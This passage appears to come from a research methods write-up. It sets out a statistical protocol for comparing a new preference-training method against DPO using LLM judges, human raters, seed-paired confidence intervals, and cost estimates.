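2. Train each method with four values of β (or its nearest equivalent) and two learning rates. Save a checkpoint after a quarter of the data and another at the end, which gives 16 candidates per method. Have one judge compare each candidate's responses with the SFT model's, in random order, and keep the best candidate. If most candidates win over 80% of the time, switch to a stronger reference. Plot all 32 win rates against divergence.
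3. Retrain each method at its best setting with ten new seeds, and match each DPO run with one run of the new method.
4. Give each of the ten pairs of runs its own 250 test prompts. Have two judges from different developers compare the responses directly, in both orders, and count a tie as half a win. Restrict the judges to a fixed answer format, as Oh and colleagues do, so that a script can read every verdict.
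5. On 500 of the test prompts, compare each method with the SFT model as well.
6. Have three people judge 300 of the direct comparisons, 30 from each pair of runs, without knowing which method wrote which response.
7. Report the average length of each method's responses, and give separate win rates for prompts on which the new method's response was longer and those on which it was shorter.

The ten pairs of runs give ten win rates for each judge. With $\bar w$ as their average and *s* as their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

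$$\bar w \pm 2.26\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{10}}$$

The interval is paired because every verdict compares the two methods on the same prompt. Each pair of runs uses its own prompts, so the spread of the ten win rates reflects variation in both seeds and prompts.

If seeds alone cause a standard deviation of three points, close to the median that Oh and colleagues measured for online DPO, the margin of error is about 3.1 points. The next table shows the effect of dividing the same 2,500 prompts differently.

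| Pairs of runs | Prompts for each pair | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 250 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 125 | 2.5 points |

All three versions need the same number of judge calls, so a team with spare compute should add seeds before adding prompts. Both runs in a direct comparison vary, so the real margins may be somewhat wider.

| Stage | Calculation | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
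| Choosing settings | 2 methods × 16 candidates × 300 prompts | 9,600 |
| Direct comparison | 2,500 prompts × 2 judges × 2 orders | 10,000 |
| Comparison with the SFT model | 2 methods × 500 prompts × 2 judges × 2 orders | 4,000 |
| **Total** | | **23,600** |

Judging two methods once each on 256 prompts takes 512 calls. The protocol needs about 46 times as many, but they would cost only about $42 in total. This figure is based on 600 tokens in and 60 out per call, at assumed prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

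The protocol requires 36 training runs. At Lu and colleagues' rates, these would take 144 GPU-hours for Pythia-2.8B and about 2,300 for an eight-billion-parameter model. Human labeling requires 900 judgments, or 30 hours at two minutes each.

A human win rate based on 300 comparisons has a margin of error of about 5.7 points. That is too wide to confirm a small gain but narrow enough to detect a judge that strongly favours one method. Correcting the judges' verdicts for their error rates would be worthwhile only with more than 300 human labels.

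The team should write down what counts as success before looking at the test results. A sensible rule would require both judges' intervals to lie above 50% and the human win rate to be at least 50%. If the new method's true win rate against DPO were 54.3%, a single judge's interval would exclude 50% about four times out of five under the assumptions above. Requiring both judges' intervals to lie above 50% lowers that chance somewhat.
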